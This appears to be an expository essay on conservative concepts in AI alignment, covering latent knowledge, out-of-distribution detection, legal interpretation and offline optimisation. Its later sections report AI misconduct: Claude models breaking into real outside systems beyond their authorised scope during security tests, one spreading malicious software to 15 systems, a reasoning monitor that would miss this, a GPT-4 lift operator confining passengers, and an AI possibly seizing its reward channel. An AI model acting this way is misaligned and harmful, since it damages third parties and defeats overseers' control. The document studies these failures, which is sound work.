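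If a diamond in a vault were mirror-imaged, the owner would still have the diamond. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond does no harm. The example's proponents conclude that an AI can't tell which of these simple changes are harmful unless it knows what people value in a dog and in a diamond. Developers could forbid mirror-imaging, but that would rule out only one such change. They could forbid all very sophisticated plans, but their system would then lose out to less cautious ones.

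The example proves less than this, because the two objects also differ physically. A diamond's carbon lattice has no handedness, so its mirror image is the same lattice, but a dog's proteins do have a handedness. An AI that knew enough biology could work out that the mirrored dog would react differently to every kind of food, and could notice that all the healthy dogs in its examples could eat. A conservative concept of "healthy" that kept this shared feature would exclude the mirrored dog, even if nobody had thought about mirroring.

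Other cases are harder to settle by physics. If a thief replaces a grandmother's diamond with an identical stone, the new stone behaves exactly like the old one, yet the family has lost something. A distance measure that included an object's history would separate the two stones, but it would also separate an old light bulb from its replacement, and hardly anyone minds having a bulb replaced. The AI can't work out from physics which objects' histories matter.

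### A boundary that keeps growing

The mirrored dog supports a more general argument about eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. An AI that predicts events well might contain information that people can't get from its sensors, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault when someone may have tampered with the cameras. A second program, the reporter, would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer yes or no. People can train the reporter only on the easy set, the cases they can judge perfectly.

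The argument assumes that developers have a method for producing reporters that are both conservative and helpful. A conservative reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. A helpful reporter correctly answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set, which rules out a reporter that merely memorises that set.

Suppose developers combine two conservative reporters and accept any case that either accepts. Neither ever accepts a case wrongly, so the combination doesn't either. The developers can therefore add the newly accepted cases to the easy set, train another predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat. A further premise is that they can always find a predictor whose calculations support another conservative and helpful reporter, as long as some cases remain outside the set.

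So if the process reaches a fixed point, meaning a boundary that another round would not change, that boundary gives the correct answer in every case. If any case remained outside, another round would enlarge the set. The proponents proved only this conditional statement and acknowledged that they had not shown that the process converges to such a point.

One critic showed how repeated improvement could fail to extend a classifier to difficult cases. The task is to decide whether essays in Hungarian are about astrology, and the easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. Each round of improvement deletes a space from the end of an essay and then classifies the shortened version. This correctly classifies some essays that are one character longer than before and end in one more space. The rounds can continue forever, but the classifier only learns to ignore trailing spaces,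 never to judge a difficult essay.

The proponents agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, for instance that each round settle a fixed share of the remaining cases. If that share were 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of the initially unsettled cases would be left after 20 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 44. But a method that could meet this requirement is much less plausible than one that could add a single case.

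The proponents meant the procedure to cast doubt on the method they had supposed, not as a recommendation. A boundary that gave an answer in every case would have to cover situations where people would first need to revise their concepts, and how people revise them depends on their values. The training data contained only factual questions, such as where a diamond was, so the proponents asked where the information about values could have come from. They came to believe that no method could guarantee both caution and generalisation from a finite set of easy cases, but they did not find a formal proof.

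Several critics replied that a learner that has drawn every justified conclusion from its data learns nothing by labelling new cases itself and then training on those labels. The proponents accepted this, but pointed out that repeated rounds of this might be steps in working out what the original data already implied. The disagreement is then about how much the easy set implies. Another critic suggested that if two possible worlds match on every easy case but differ on a new one, a conservative reporter must refuse the new one. The proponents worried that this argument would also seem to rule out learning to tell cats from dogs.

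The results on unanimous classifiers largely answer the question of what counts as close to a clear example, because in those results both learning and its guarantee depend on which rules the learner considers. Any information about values that is missing from the labels must therefore come from the choice of those rules.

Another objection is that no real reporter would be perfectly conservative, and each round adds its mistakes to the training data for the next. One critic imagined a device with 20 on-off switches and therefore 2^20 possible states, half of them safe. If the method mislabels one state in 1,024 and adds one state per round, the chance of making no mistakes in all the rounds is less than 1 in 10^222. The proponents suggested training several reporters and accepting only the cases that all of them accept. If their errors were independent, two reporters that each wrongly accept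 1 per cent of cases would both wrongly accept only 0.01 per cent.

The reporters need not be independent. However many there are, they can all be wrong about the same 1 per cent, and then combining them gains nothing. The proponents suggested giving each reporter a different sensor, such as a camera, a laser scanner or a microphone. But these sensors all record the same world and can share a blind spot. If a mirrored dog looked and sounded normal, all three would record it as a normal dog.

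### Whether knowing when to stop requires values

Other critics questioned whether the boundary has to cover every case. If a plan would take the diamond apart molecule by molecule and rebuild it, the reporter can call the result ambiguous, and the planner can choose a different plan. Similarly, to make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, the planner can aim for an outcome in which there is clearly nobody in the volcano, without having to classify every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not a person.

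This objection rejects the premise that another helpful reporter is always available. The boundary might grow for a while and then stop at some set that the examples, together with modest assumptions, clearly support. A related criticism is that the argument shifts from questions with objective answers to questions whose meaning depends on what the person asking wants. The more questions of the second kind it includes, the less reason there is to believe the premise.

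The proponents replied that to stop in the right place, a system must recognise when people would want to adjust their concepts, which already requires knowing their values. They gave the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have fit this pilot into the scheme in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes.

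An AI could handle the foreign pilot cautiously while knowing much less than the organisers. In its examples, every licensed pilot was experienced and every unlicensed pilot was inexperienced. It could notice that this pilot has only one of the two features and decline to judge, without knowing which feature matters. But suppose the unlicensed pilots in the examples were all called John, Sarah or Kelly. An inexperienced, unlicensed pilot called Maria also differs from every example, and an AI that declined to judge whenever a case differed from its examples would never answer.

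To stop in sensible places, the AI therefore needs to know which features could matter, but not how much each matters or what to do when they conflict. Even this limited knowledge greatly reduces the number of examples it needs. Suppose that each case has 20 yes-or-no features. If the AI knows that only five of them could matter, it needs just 32 examples, one for each combination of those five, to settle every case. If any of the 20 could matter, it would need more than a million.

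The examples themselves provide some of this knowledge. If healthy dogs appear in many positions, that is evidence that position doesn't matter. Molecular handedness never varied, so a cautious AI could refuse to mirror either the dog or the diamond, though it would then reject some harmless plans for diamonds. But every new case differs from all the training examples in some way, if only because it occurs after training ended. The AI needs background knowledge to decide that handedness matters and the date doesn't, and some of that knowledge is about what people care about. The claim that stopping requires values is therefore right in a weak form, but it doesn't follow that an AI needs a complete theory of human values before it can stop safely.

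### How well machines notice unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning researchers study a practical version of this question, called out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and researchers test whether the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

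*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that detectors now do very well on inputs far from the training data, but still perform worse on inputs that resemble the familiar classes. These similar inputs are more worrying for a conservative boundary, because a system that expects a burrito may reject a photograph of a lorry but still accept a burrito containing an unusual poison.

Theory had already given reasons to expect trouble. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance, whatever unfamiliar data turns up. They proved that it can't do so in general if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, because the training data don't show how often an ambiguous input will come from the unfamiliar source. Even without overlap,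 a standard type of neural network can do so only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The prospects are better for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the familiar ones. They concluded that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea of a neutral distance more directly. Many detectors measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes from an input before assigning a label. Training favours only features that help the network tell its training classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance-based detector scored 0.537, barely better than chance.

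Even when the useful features are present, developers have to choose which ones the detector should count. Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and restricted a detector to the combinations of features that best exposed a particular set of unfamiliar images. Its score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the combinations that exposed one set made the detector worse at recognising others. The best way to measure distance therefore depended on the unfamiliar images, which developers don't have when they build the detector.

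The same dependence appears with plain numbers. Li and colleagues consider familiar numbers that scatter around 0 and unfamiliar ones that scatter around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true distribution of the familiar numbers rates numbers as stranger the farther they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector whose model wrongly places the familiar numbers far below 0 rates higher numbers as stranger and reaches 0.92. If the unfamiliar numbers scattered around −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 0.86, but the wrong one would drop to 0.08. The accurate model is the sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which side of 0 the unfamiliar numbers will center on, though it isn't the best for either case.

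Detectors that rely on a network's uncertainty wrongly accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images, on average across 14 networks, when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Larger networks and more data improved detection slowly. Even with the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, any detector using the model's features would still have an error rate above 5 per cent on a hard set of images.

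Developers can also add a class for "anything else", but the network then learns to reject only things similar to the examples they put in it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

For value concepts, the result most relevant to whether closeness can be free of values comes from *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025), which studies detectors that learn their features without labels. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, and the training task depends only on the first. A network that keeps only what the task needs then retains no information about the second part, so no detector built on its features can detect unfamiliar labels that depend on that part. In the paper's example, the detector is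 meant to detect unfamiliar facial expressions, but the network's features depend little on the eyebrows and mouth.

Their proof also covers the case in which developers select the training data by label. Collecting only smiling faces doesn't help if the network can do the task using features independent of smiling. The same risk applies to a conservative concept learned from positive examples alone. Complete independence is rare, but Yang and colleagues show that errors remain high when the features carry only a little information about the labels. Labels reduce the problem by marking the differences people care about, but the dogs that looked like cats show that labels may still leave out the difference that matters later.

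Ranking cases by their distance from the examples can also put them in the wrong order. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods, including on a network trained to classify skin lesions. Some of the new photographs had ink marks on the skin, which the training photographs lacked. Most methods detected red ink better than black, even though red ink looks more like the lesions and so might be expected to be harder to detect. One standard method's AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink. The effect also appeared when the team digitally changed the colours of objects in the photographs, so other differences between the images didn't cause it.

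Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour already varies a lot in the network's features, and that many methods give less weight to directions in which familiar data vary a lot. This is a reasonable way to ignore harmless variation, but here it also makes the methods miss something new. They also chose not to define a fixed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because setting one in advance would assume a perfect detector.

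Some failures come from the detector and others from the features. *MOOD* (2026) compared 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. In one group of tasks, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar materials separated them with an AUROC between 0.7 and 1, while the detector with the best average scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The features contained the information needed to separate the materials, but the detector could not use it without labelled examples. In another group, even the classifier did little better than chance, so a better distance measure on the same features would not have helped.

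*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced one reported failure to a faulty test, in which the supposedly unfamiliar class was part of the training data. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar, but this was scored as an error. When the researchers removed the class from training, the detector's score rose from 0.326 to 0.911. Some results on near inputs may therefore be too pessimistic, but this mistake cannot explain why a network that was never trained to tell dogs from cats treats them as similar.

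An AI that plans has to judge outcomes that haven't happened yet, so it measures the distance to a predicted situation. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) gives exact conditions under which this fails. Suppose the real outcome moves by at least 1 unit for every unit of change in the action, but the AI's prediction moves by at most 0.1, and the detector accepts any prediction that moves by up to 0.5. If the AI changes a familiar action by 4 units, the prediction moves by at most 0.4, so the detector accepts it. The real outcome moves by at least 4, so the prediction is wrong by at least 3.6 even if it was exact for the familiar action.

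## Which concepts should be narrow and which should be wide

Even a perfect measure of distance would only identify the doubtful cases, and the AI would still have to decide whether a concept includes them. Applying a concept only to clear cases is cautious when a cooking robot leaves a doubtful dish out of "safe to eat", because someone can eat something else. The same rule is reckless when it leaves a doubtful being out of "person", or a doubtful injury out of "harm", because it removes a protection.

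Arbital's examples, burritos and smiles, are things the AI is trying to produce, so calling something a burrito permits the AI to make it and serve it. The proposal doesn't cover concepts that forbid action. If we extend it to them, concepts that permit action should be narrow and concepts that forbid it should be wide.

Unanimity gives the rule an exact form. If h₁, …, hₖ are the plausible versions of a concept, the narrow concept is the part they all share (h₁ ∩ … ∩ hₖ), and the wide concept contains a case if at least one version does (h₁ ∪ … ∪ hₖ). A case lies outside the wide concept only if it lies outside every version, so

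not (h₁ ∪ … ∪ hₖ) = (not h₁) ∩ … ∩ (not hₖ).

A wide "harm" is therefore the same as a narrow "harmless", and under both halves of the rule the AI acts only when every plausible reading permits it. If one reading counts everything as harm, the AI isn't allowed to do anything, just as the exact list prevented any new number from being accepted unanimously.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, applied the same reversal to an AI that might predict people by simulating them in such detail that the simulations were people too. Deleting them afterwards could be a moral catastrophe. His test labels a computation either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for many computations that aren't people, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for one that is. A test that cleared only rocks would meet this standard, but it would be too limited to be useful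 because nobody could build a working AI from what it cleared.

### How courts treat doubtful cases

Lawyers have long worked with general words whose edges are unclear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart wrote that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra of debatable cases" that share some features with the standard case and lack others. The core corresponds to clear cases and the penumbra to edge cases. The facts don't dictate an answer in the penumbra, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart thought the soundness of such a decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

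Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park. In ordinary speech the truck is clearly a vehicle. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone can fix a rule's core cases, because he thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. An AI that read "vehicle" widely would stop the town from putting up the monument. The same gap between word and purpose is more dangerous in a licensing concept, because a poisoned burrito is still a burrito in ordinary speech, and an AI licensed to make burritos could make a poisoned one.

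*Canons of Construction* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the rule of lenity, under which American courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. When a statute gives injured people a remedy, courts may instead read it broadly to serve its purpose.

Whether a concept should be narrow or wide depends on what applying it lets whoever applies it do. Courts that follow lenity read criminal statutes narrowly, which looks like an exception to the rule about width because these statutes forbid things. But a criminal statute also licenses the state to punish, and the court has to decide about punishment, so for the court "crime" is a licensing concept.

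An AI that applied lenity to its own prohibitions would therefore read them narrowly when it should read them widely. *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (Sidhu, 2025) describes the case of Van Buren, a police officer who broke department policy by searching a police database for purposes unrelated to his work. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the crime of exceeding "authorized access" covers only information or areas that a person isn't authorised to enter, such as a folder behind a password. The Court observed that a broader reading would have made criminals of employees who read personal email at work. The narrow reading is a sensible limit on whom the state may imprison, but as a guide to conduct it would let an AI use any record it could open for any purpose.

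The legal precedent is also weaker than one would expect from the maxim. Courts turn to lenity only when a statute is still ambiguous after they have used their other tools, and judges disagree about how much ambiguity is enough. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, goes further by requiring judges to construe crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy (Article 22, as reproduced in CJAD's *Nullum crimen sine lege*). But Schabas reports in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute* that the principle has been "rarely cited and even more rarely applied".

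Some statutes use the same words to give victims a remedy and to define a crime. If a court reads those words broadly in a civil case, later courts must either give them a second, narrower meaning in criminal cases or let the broad reading create new crimes. Neither option is satisfactory, and the same problem can arise when an AI's rules use one word for two purposes.

### One word with two jobs

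*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which the language model GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Earlier passengers had told the model that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone had to stay where they were. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside. It let them out only after a later prompt indicated that time had passed.

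Reading "harm" widely has opposite effects in the two halves of that law. The ban on injuring people would then cover locking them in a lift, but the duty to prevent harm would give the robot a reason to lock them in. The right width therefore depends on which duty the word appears in. The AI needs a wide concept of the harm it must not cause and a narrow concept of the harm it may intervene to stop.

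He and colleagues also measured how narrowly or broadly models read rules by default. Five models judged real conversations against 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Each model judged once without guidance, once with an instruction to read the rule narrowly and once with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the team checked which verdict matched the unguided one.

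All five models leaned towards broad readings overall. Most of them leaned towards narrow readings of two rules, one telling the AI to avoid toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm, and the other telling it not to harm or offend any non-Western cultural tradition. The readings were broadest for rules about minimising existential risks to humanity and about supporting life, liberty and personal security. The team chose these four rules to illustrate the extremes, so they don't establish a pattern. If they were typical, the models would be doing the reverse of what the asymmetry requires, by reading prohibitions narrowly and giving wide readings to broad goals, which might justify intervening.

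Developers could specify how narrowly or widely each rule should be read. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, models generally agreed more when they had an instruction about how to interpret the rule, though some instructions helped much less than others. But models can also agree on a wrong interpretation.

### Copies, insects and patients

A digital copy of a human mind is a good test of how wide the concept "person" should be, because every person in an AI's examples would have had a body. A narrow concept excludes the copy, so the AI could delete it like any other file. A wide one protects it. But people can also give consent and approve payments, and in those cases "person" is a licensing concept, meaning that it permits the AI to act. If a copy of an account holder asks for a transfer, a wide concept would let it empty the original's account. The AI should therefore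 count the copy as a person when deciding whether to delete it, but not when deciding whether it can authorize a transfer.

This works unless the copy is in distress and asks the AI to shut it down. The wide concept forbids deletion, and the narrow one gives the copy's request no authority. The AI would therefore keep running a mind that may be suffering and has asked to be shut down.

It can be uncertain whether an AI has a mind even if it isn't a copy of anyone. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. One argument for a wide reading in such cases draws on how we ordinarily judge risk. Driving drunk is wrong even though the driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, because a non-negligible chance of grave harm counts against an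 action. On the same reasoning, if a being has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, people should give its interests some weight. The argument's proponents set the threshold for a non-negligible chance at one in a thousand, which they consider generous to sceptics.

The same arithmetic shows where the asymmetry comes from. Let p be the probability that a being is conscious, c the cost of protecting it needlessly, and d the cost of failing to protect it if it is conscious. Protection is worthwhile when p × d exceeds (1 − p) × c, which means when

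p > c / (c + d).

If failing to protect something is 999 times as bad as protecting it needlessly, a robot should protect anything with more than a one in a thousand chance of needing protection, so the concept of what to protect is very wide. If serving a poisonous dish is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the robot should serve a dish only when the probability that it is safe is above 0.999, so "safe to eat" is very narrow.

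Protecting insects that may not be sentient can have drawbacks. Suppose an AI that manages a farm is deciding whether to spray a field, which would kill ten million insects. If its concept of "sentient being" is wide enough to include insects, and it is forbidden to harm sentient beings, it can't spray, and probably can't plough either. Critics of the wide reading worry that beings that certainly matter will give up something for beings that may feel nothing. Proponents reply that treating a conscious being as a thing is generally the worse mistake, and that a being can be given partial weight. One with a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, for example, might get 10 per cent of the usual weight.

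Weighting insects by their chance of being conscious replaces the ban with a difficult calculation. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, ten million insects count as much as 10,000 that are certainly conscious. The wide concept requires the AI to take the insects into account, but whether to spray depends on how much an insect's life is worth, which the concept's boundary doesn't determine.

Medical cases are harder still, because amputating an infected leg harms the patient and so does letting the infection spread. A wide concept of "harm" covers both, so the AI is not allowed to operate or to wait. In the formula, c and d are both large. When they are equal, the threshold is one half, which favours neither a narrow concept nor a wide one.

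Developers could keep the prohibition wide and add a narrow exception for established treatments that the patient has agreed to. This would permit most surgery. But suppose the patient is unconscious, there is nobody to ask, and only an untested drug might save their life. The exception doesn't apply, so the AI has to compare the harm the drug might do with the harm of withholding it. This is the kind of value judgement that a conservative boundary was supposed to spare it.

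### What counts as an authorised target

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find secret information by attacking a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions didn't list which systems were in scope. They stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

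One model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed against its intended target, then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. When researchers later paused the recorded run at various points and questioned the model, 89 per cent of the time it said the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time it said it had authorisation. It based this on the company's system being reachable from the exercise network and sharing the target's name. When asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

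The team then edited the record and let the model continue. An entry showing the company was a years-old business barely changed how often the model acted against it (67 per cent, compared with 69). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

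A narrow concept of "authorised target" could have stopped this attack, but only if it required permission from someone entitled to give it. The real company was very close to the clear example in name and reachability, but nobody with that authority had permitted the attack. Permission is a matter of history, like the difference between a grandmother's diamond and an identical stone, and the AI would have had to look for it.

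Claude Mythos 5 did damage because it applied the concept "simulated" to real systems. It uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, where 15 outside systems installed it, while describing the internet in its written reasoning as part of the exercise. Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received, one at a time, to separate copies of it, and the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1 per cent of its actions.

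The model used the concept "simulated" to justify the attack, so that concept should have been narrow, requiring positive evidence for each system the model touched. A narrow concept of "authorised target" might have made it unnecessary to ask whether the systems were simulated, since the public library was not the target machine whether it was real or an imitation. This caution could have hindered the model even in the exercise, because Anthropic thinks uploading such a package may have been an intended solution.

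It is less clear that the model would have applied a narrow concept faithfully. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models mistook real targets for simulated ones. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but didn't noticeably change what it did. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of re-runs when the latest message reminded it that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

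The boundary would therefore have needed checking at every step, probably by something other than the model doing the task. A separate checker might still fail if it relied on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated.

A narrow concept would also have left these models with nothing to attack, so they would have needed a way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it went on to break into other people's systems. Another model's target had shut down partway through the task. When Anthropic re-ran that incident, this time telling the model that it could end the task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of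 discovering that the target was gone.

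## Strong search inside a tight boundary

Even when a concept has the right width, the AI has to choose among the cases that fit it. A cooking robot looks for the cheapest "safe burrito", or the one customers like best, rather than picking one at random, and whatever makes that burrito the cheapest or best liked may also make it dangerous.

Suppose ten measurements, such as salt, fat and temperature, describe each burrito, and the learner draws the tightest box around the good examples. This is the rectangle method with more dimensions, and it never accepts a false positive if the true concept is also a box. But suppose the good burritos form a ball, because a burrito can be extreme in one respect but not in several at once. With enough examples, the box nearly touches the ball on every side. The ball fills 79 per cent of the box when there are two measurements, but 0.25 per cent when there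 are ten, and the rest of the box consists of false positives. Tests on more good burritos would not reveal these errors, because good burritos all lie inside the ball. A search for a burrito that is high on all ten measurements ends at a corner of the box, more than three times as far from the centre as any example.

When Yudkowsky proposed the idea on Arbital, he suggested that an AI that stays near the middle of its examples might avoid both bizarre extremes and options its makers never imagined. But if developers rely on conservatism for this, it becomes a "mission-critical component" that must have no loopholes. He thought the central idea might be simple enough to have none. He also thought it possible that a narrow concept would still contain a few dangerous cases, and that a strong enough search for the best case by some other criterion would find them.

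How much a search raises the risk depends on the kind of error. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies the use of a learned model to choose among designs without testing each one. If the model's errors are unbiased and very large ones are rare enough, its overestimate of the top-scoring design grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, if all the candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the model overestimates the top scorer among 512 by about 3 standard deviations on average, and the top scorer among a million by about 4.9.

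Rare but large errors are worse. If the model badly overrates one candidate in a thousand, a check of 100 random candidates would miss the fault 90 per cent of the time. But a pool of 512 has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one overrated candidate, which the search may then choose. High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this, because Ma and Zhao prove that a model can be arbitrarily close to perfect by the usual measure of fit and still rank the worst candidate first.

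In one real case, a search for new materials ranked millions of possible crystals by predicted stability, and an automated laboratory guided by the rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds had been misidentified or were already known.

### Two patches

Yudkowsky suggested two ways to make the boundary safer. In the first, the AI flags any step or expected result that falls outside the boundary and waits for a user to check it. The AI might plan to buy tortillas and beans as usual but assemble them with a nanomachine, and the user would have to check only the nanomachine. Searching only for plans with no steps outside the boundary would instead favour any dangerous step that the boundary happens to accept. If flags carry no penalty, the search isn't pushed towards plans that avoid them.

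In practice, checking flags would take time, so an AI that preferred quick plans would again favour steps that avoid being flagged. Yudkowsky conceded that the patch has the standard problems of user checking. For instance, a user may not understand what the nanomachine does. The user also never sees a dangerous step that lies inside the boundary.

The second patch addresses those steps by having the AI treat an accepted case as exceptional if it is the only one with some further property that the AI is searching for. Suppose a robot wants customers to return the next day. Of the million burritos that fit its concept, just one would bring everyone back, because its mix of ordinary spices is addictive. The robot would treat that burrito as exceptional because no other accepted burrito has this effect, even if nobody had ever thought of addictive burritos.

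Yudkowsky noticed that this rule might have a self-reference problem, since any event the AI plans is special because the AI has planned it. For example, only one of the accepted burritos is the one the robot has decided to make. If that property counts, the robot must reject that burrito, then the next one it chooses, and so on.

Ignoring properties that refer to the robot's own plans isn't enough, because a search for the best option usually ends with something unique, such as the cheapest accepted burrito. The robot could instead require at least a hundred accepted burritos to be close to the chosen one. That would permit a cheap burrito, since many others are nearly as cheap, and it might block the addictive one. But a search that finds one addictive recipe can probably find a hundred variants of it by changing the amount of rice. The robot would need to know which differences make two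 recipes distinct, so this requirement brings back the problem of defining closeness.

### Training against the search

Taylor and colleagues examined the obvious methods for getting a conservative concept and found problems with all of them. The simplest is to train a classifier on positive and negative examples, then make whatever it accepts with the most confidence. This works only if the negative examples are representative of the bad cases the classifier will be given. Cups and shoes may be good negative examples for a classifier that sorts the contents of a garage. But an AI that maximises a classifier's confidence will produce adversarial examples, which exploit the classifier's errors as the altered panda photograph did, and the training set contains few of these.

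A commenter on Arbital's page thought that classifiers trained on adversarial examples might already be learning more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues were less hopeful, because people may find it difficult to label many weird objects correctly, and many models still have other adversarial examples after such training. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a goal from observed behaviour, also learns a simple rule by default, and maximising that rule leads to edge cases.

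Imitation has the opposite problem. If one network makes objects and a second tries to tell them from the real examples, the second may always find a difference that the first can't avoid, such as the paint on the screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues also considered reducing each example to a few important features and requiring new objects to match only those. This would allow differences in paint, but the network that extracts the features may have adversarial examples, such as a bizarre object that it gives the same features as a screwdriver.

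Engineers face a similar problem when they have records of past designs but can't afford to test new ones. A network learns to predict how well a design will perform, and an optimiser then changes a design step by step to raise the prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared methods for doing this on seven tasks. One task was to design a body shape for a simulated four-legged robot. The best shape in the records scored 0.565. When an ordinary network guided the search, the best of its 128 proposals scored only 0.293 on average.

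Their remedy trains the network against the search itself. During training, the optimiser takes 50 steps from a recorded design towards higher predictions. The network then learns to lower its scores for the designs that the optimiser reaches and raise its scores for the recorded ones, by minimising

½ × E + α × (S − R).

E is the average squared error on the records, S is the average score of the designs the search found, and R is the average score of the recorded designs. If α is too small, the network still overrates strange designs, and if it is too large, the optimiser can't move away from the records. The method averaged 0.985 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method, and beat the best recorded design in every task.

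The proof behind the method covers only searches with no more steps than were used in training. Within that limit, under certain smoothness assumptions and with a large enough α, the network doesn't, on average, overrate the designs that the optimiser reaches. That average could still hide one badly overrated design. In experiments, performance also held up fairly well over longer searches, but a different kind of search might reach designs that the training never penalised.

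Later work on such problems has largely relied on conservative methods, according to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026). Some of these methods are much simpler. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the optimiser is not allowed to choose a wing whose distance from its 20 nearest training designs exceeds a fixed limit. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that the records may contain few designs like the best ones, a difficulty that conservative methods can't remove.

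Ma and Zhao propose checking the designs that the search actually selects. Engineers repeatedly draw a pool of candidates, let the model choose a winner, and test only the winners. If 300 winners in a row pass, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the model badly overrates its choice less than 1 per cent of the time. With pools of 512, testing random candidates instead might take about 150,000 tests to give the same assurance. The result no longer applies once the engineers retrain the model or the candidates change. If one failure in a hundred is too many, the engineers need more tests, and certifying a rate below one in a million would take about three million.

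### A judge instead of a boundary

Such tests require some way to find out how good a design is. If people have one, Christiano argued, they may not need conservative concepts at all. He distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend "burrito" from its examples in the way they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever a judge would identify as one given enough time, where the judge is some process that people can actually run. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about the judge's verdict.

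In the second situation, reward alone can make the AI cautious. Suppose an approved burrito earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns nothing. A strange burrito with a 90 per cent chance of approval has an expected reward of 0.9, while a typical one with a 99.9 per cent chance has an expected reward of 0.999, so the AI makes the typical one. This is why Christiano expected an ordinary learner to find "definitely a burrito" by itself if the concept is easy to learn.

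This makes the AI cautious about the judge's verdict rather than about the burrito itself. If the judge can't detect a certain poison, a burrito containing it may also have a 99.9 per cent chance of approval. Yudkowsky raised this doubt and asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with, since the AI might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward.

Christiano thought a modestly stronger judge might be enough, and he suggested several ways to help it. The judge could evaluate each step of a plan before the AI carried it out. It could also inspect the AI's computations and change the AI's training to make them easier to understand. The remaining problem was that even a burrito maker weaker than the judge might think of something the judge happened not to consider.

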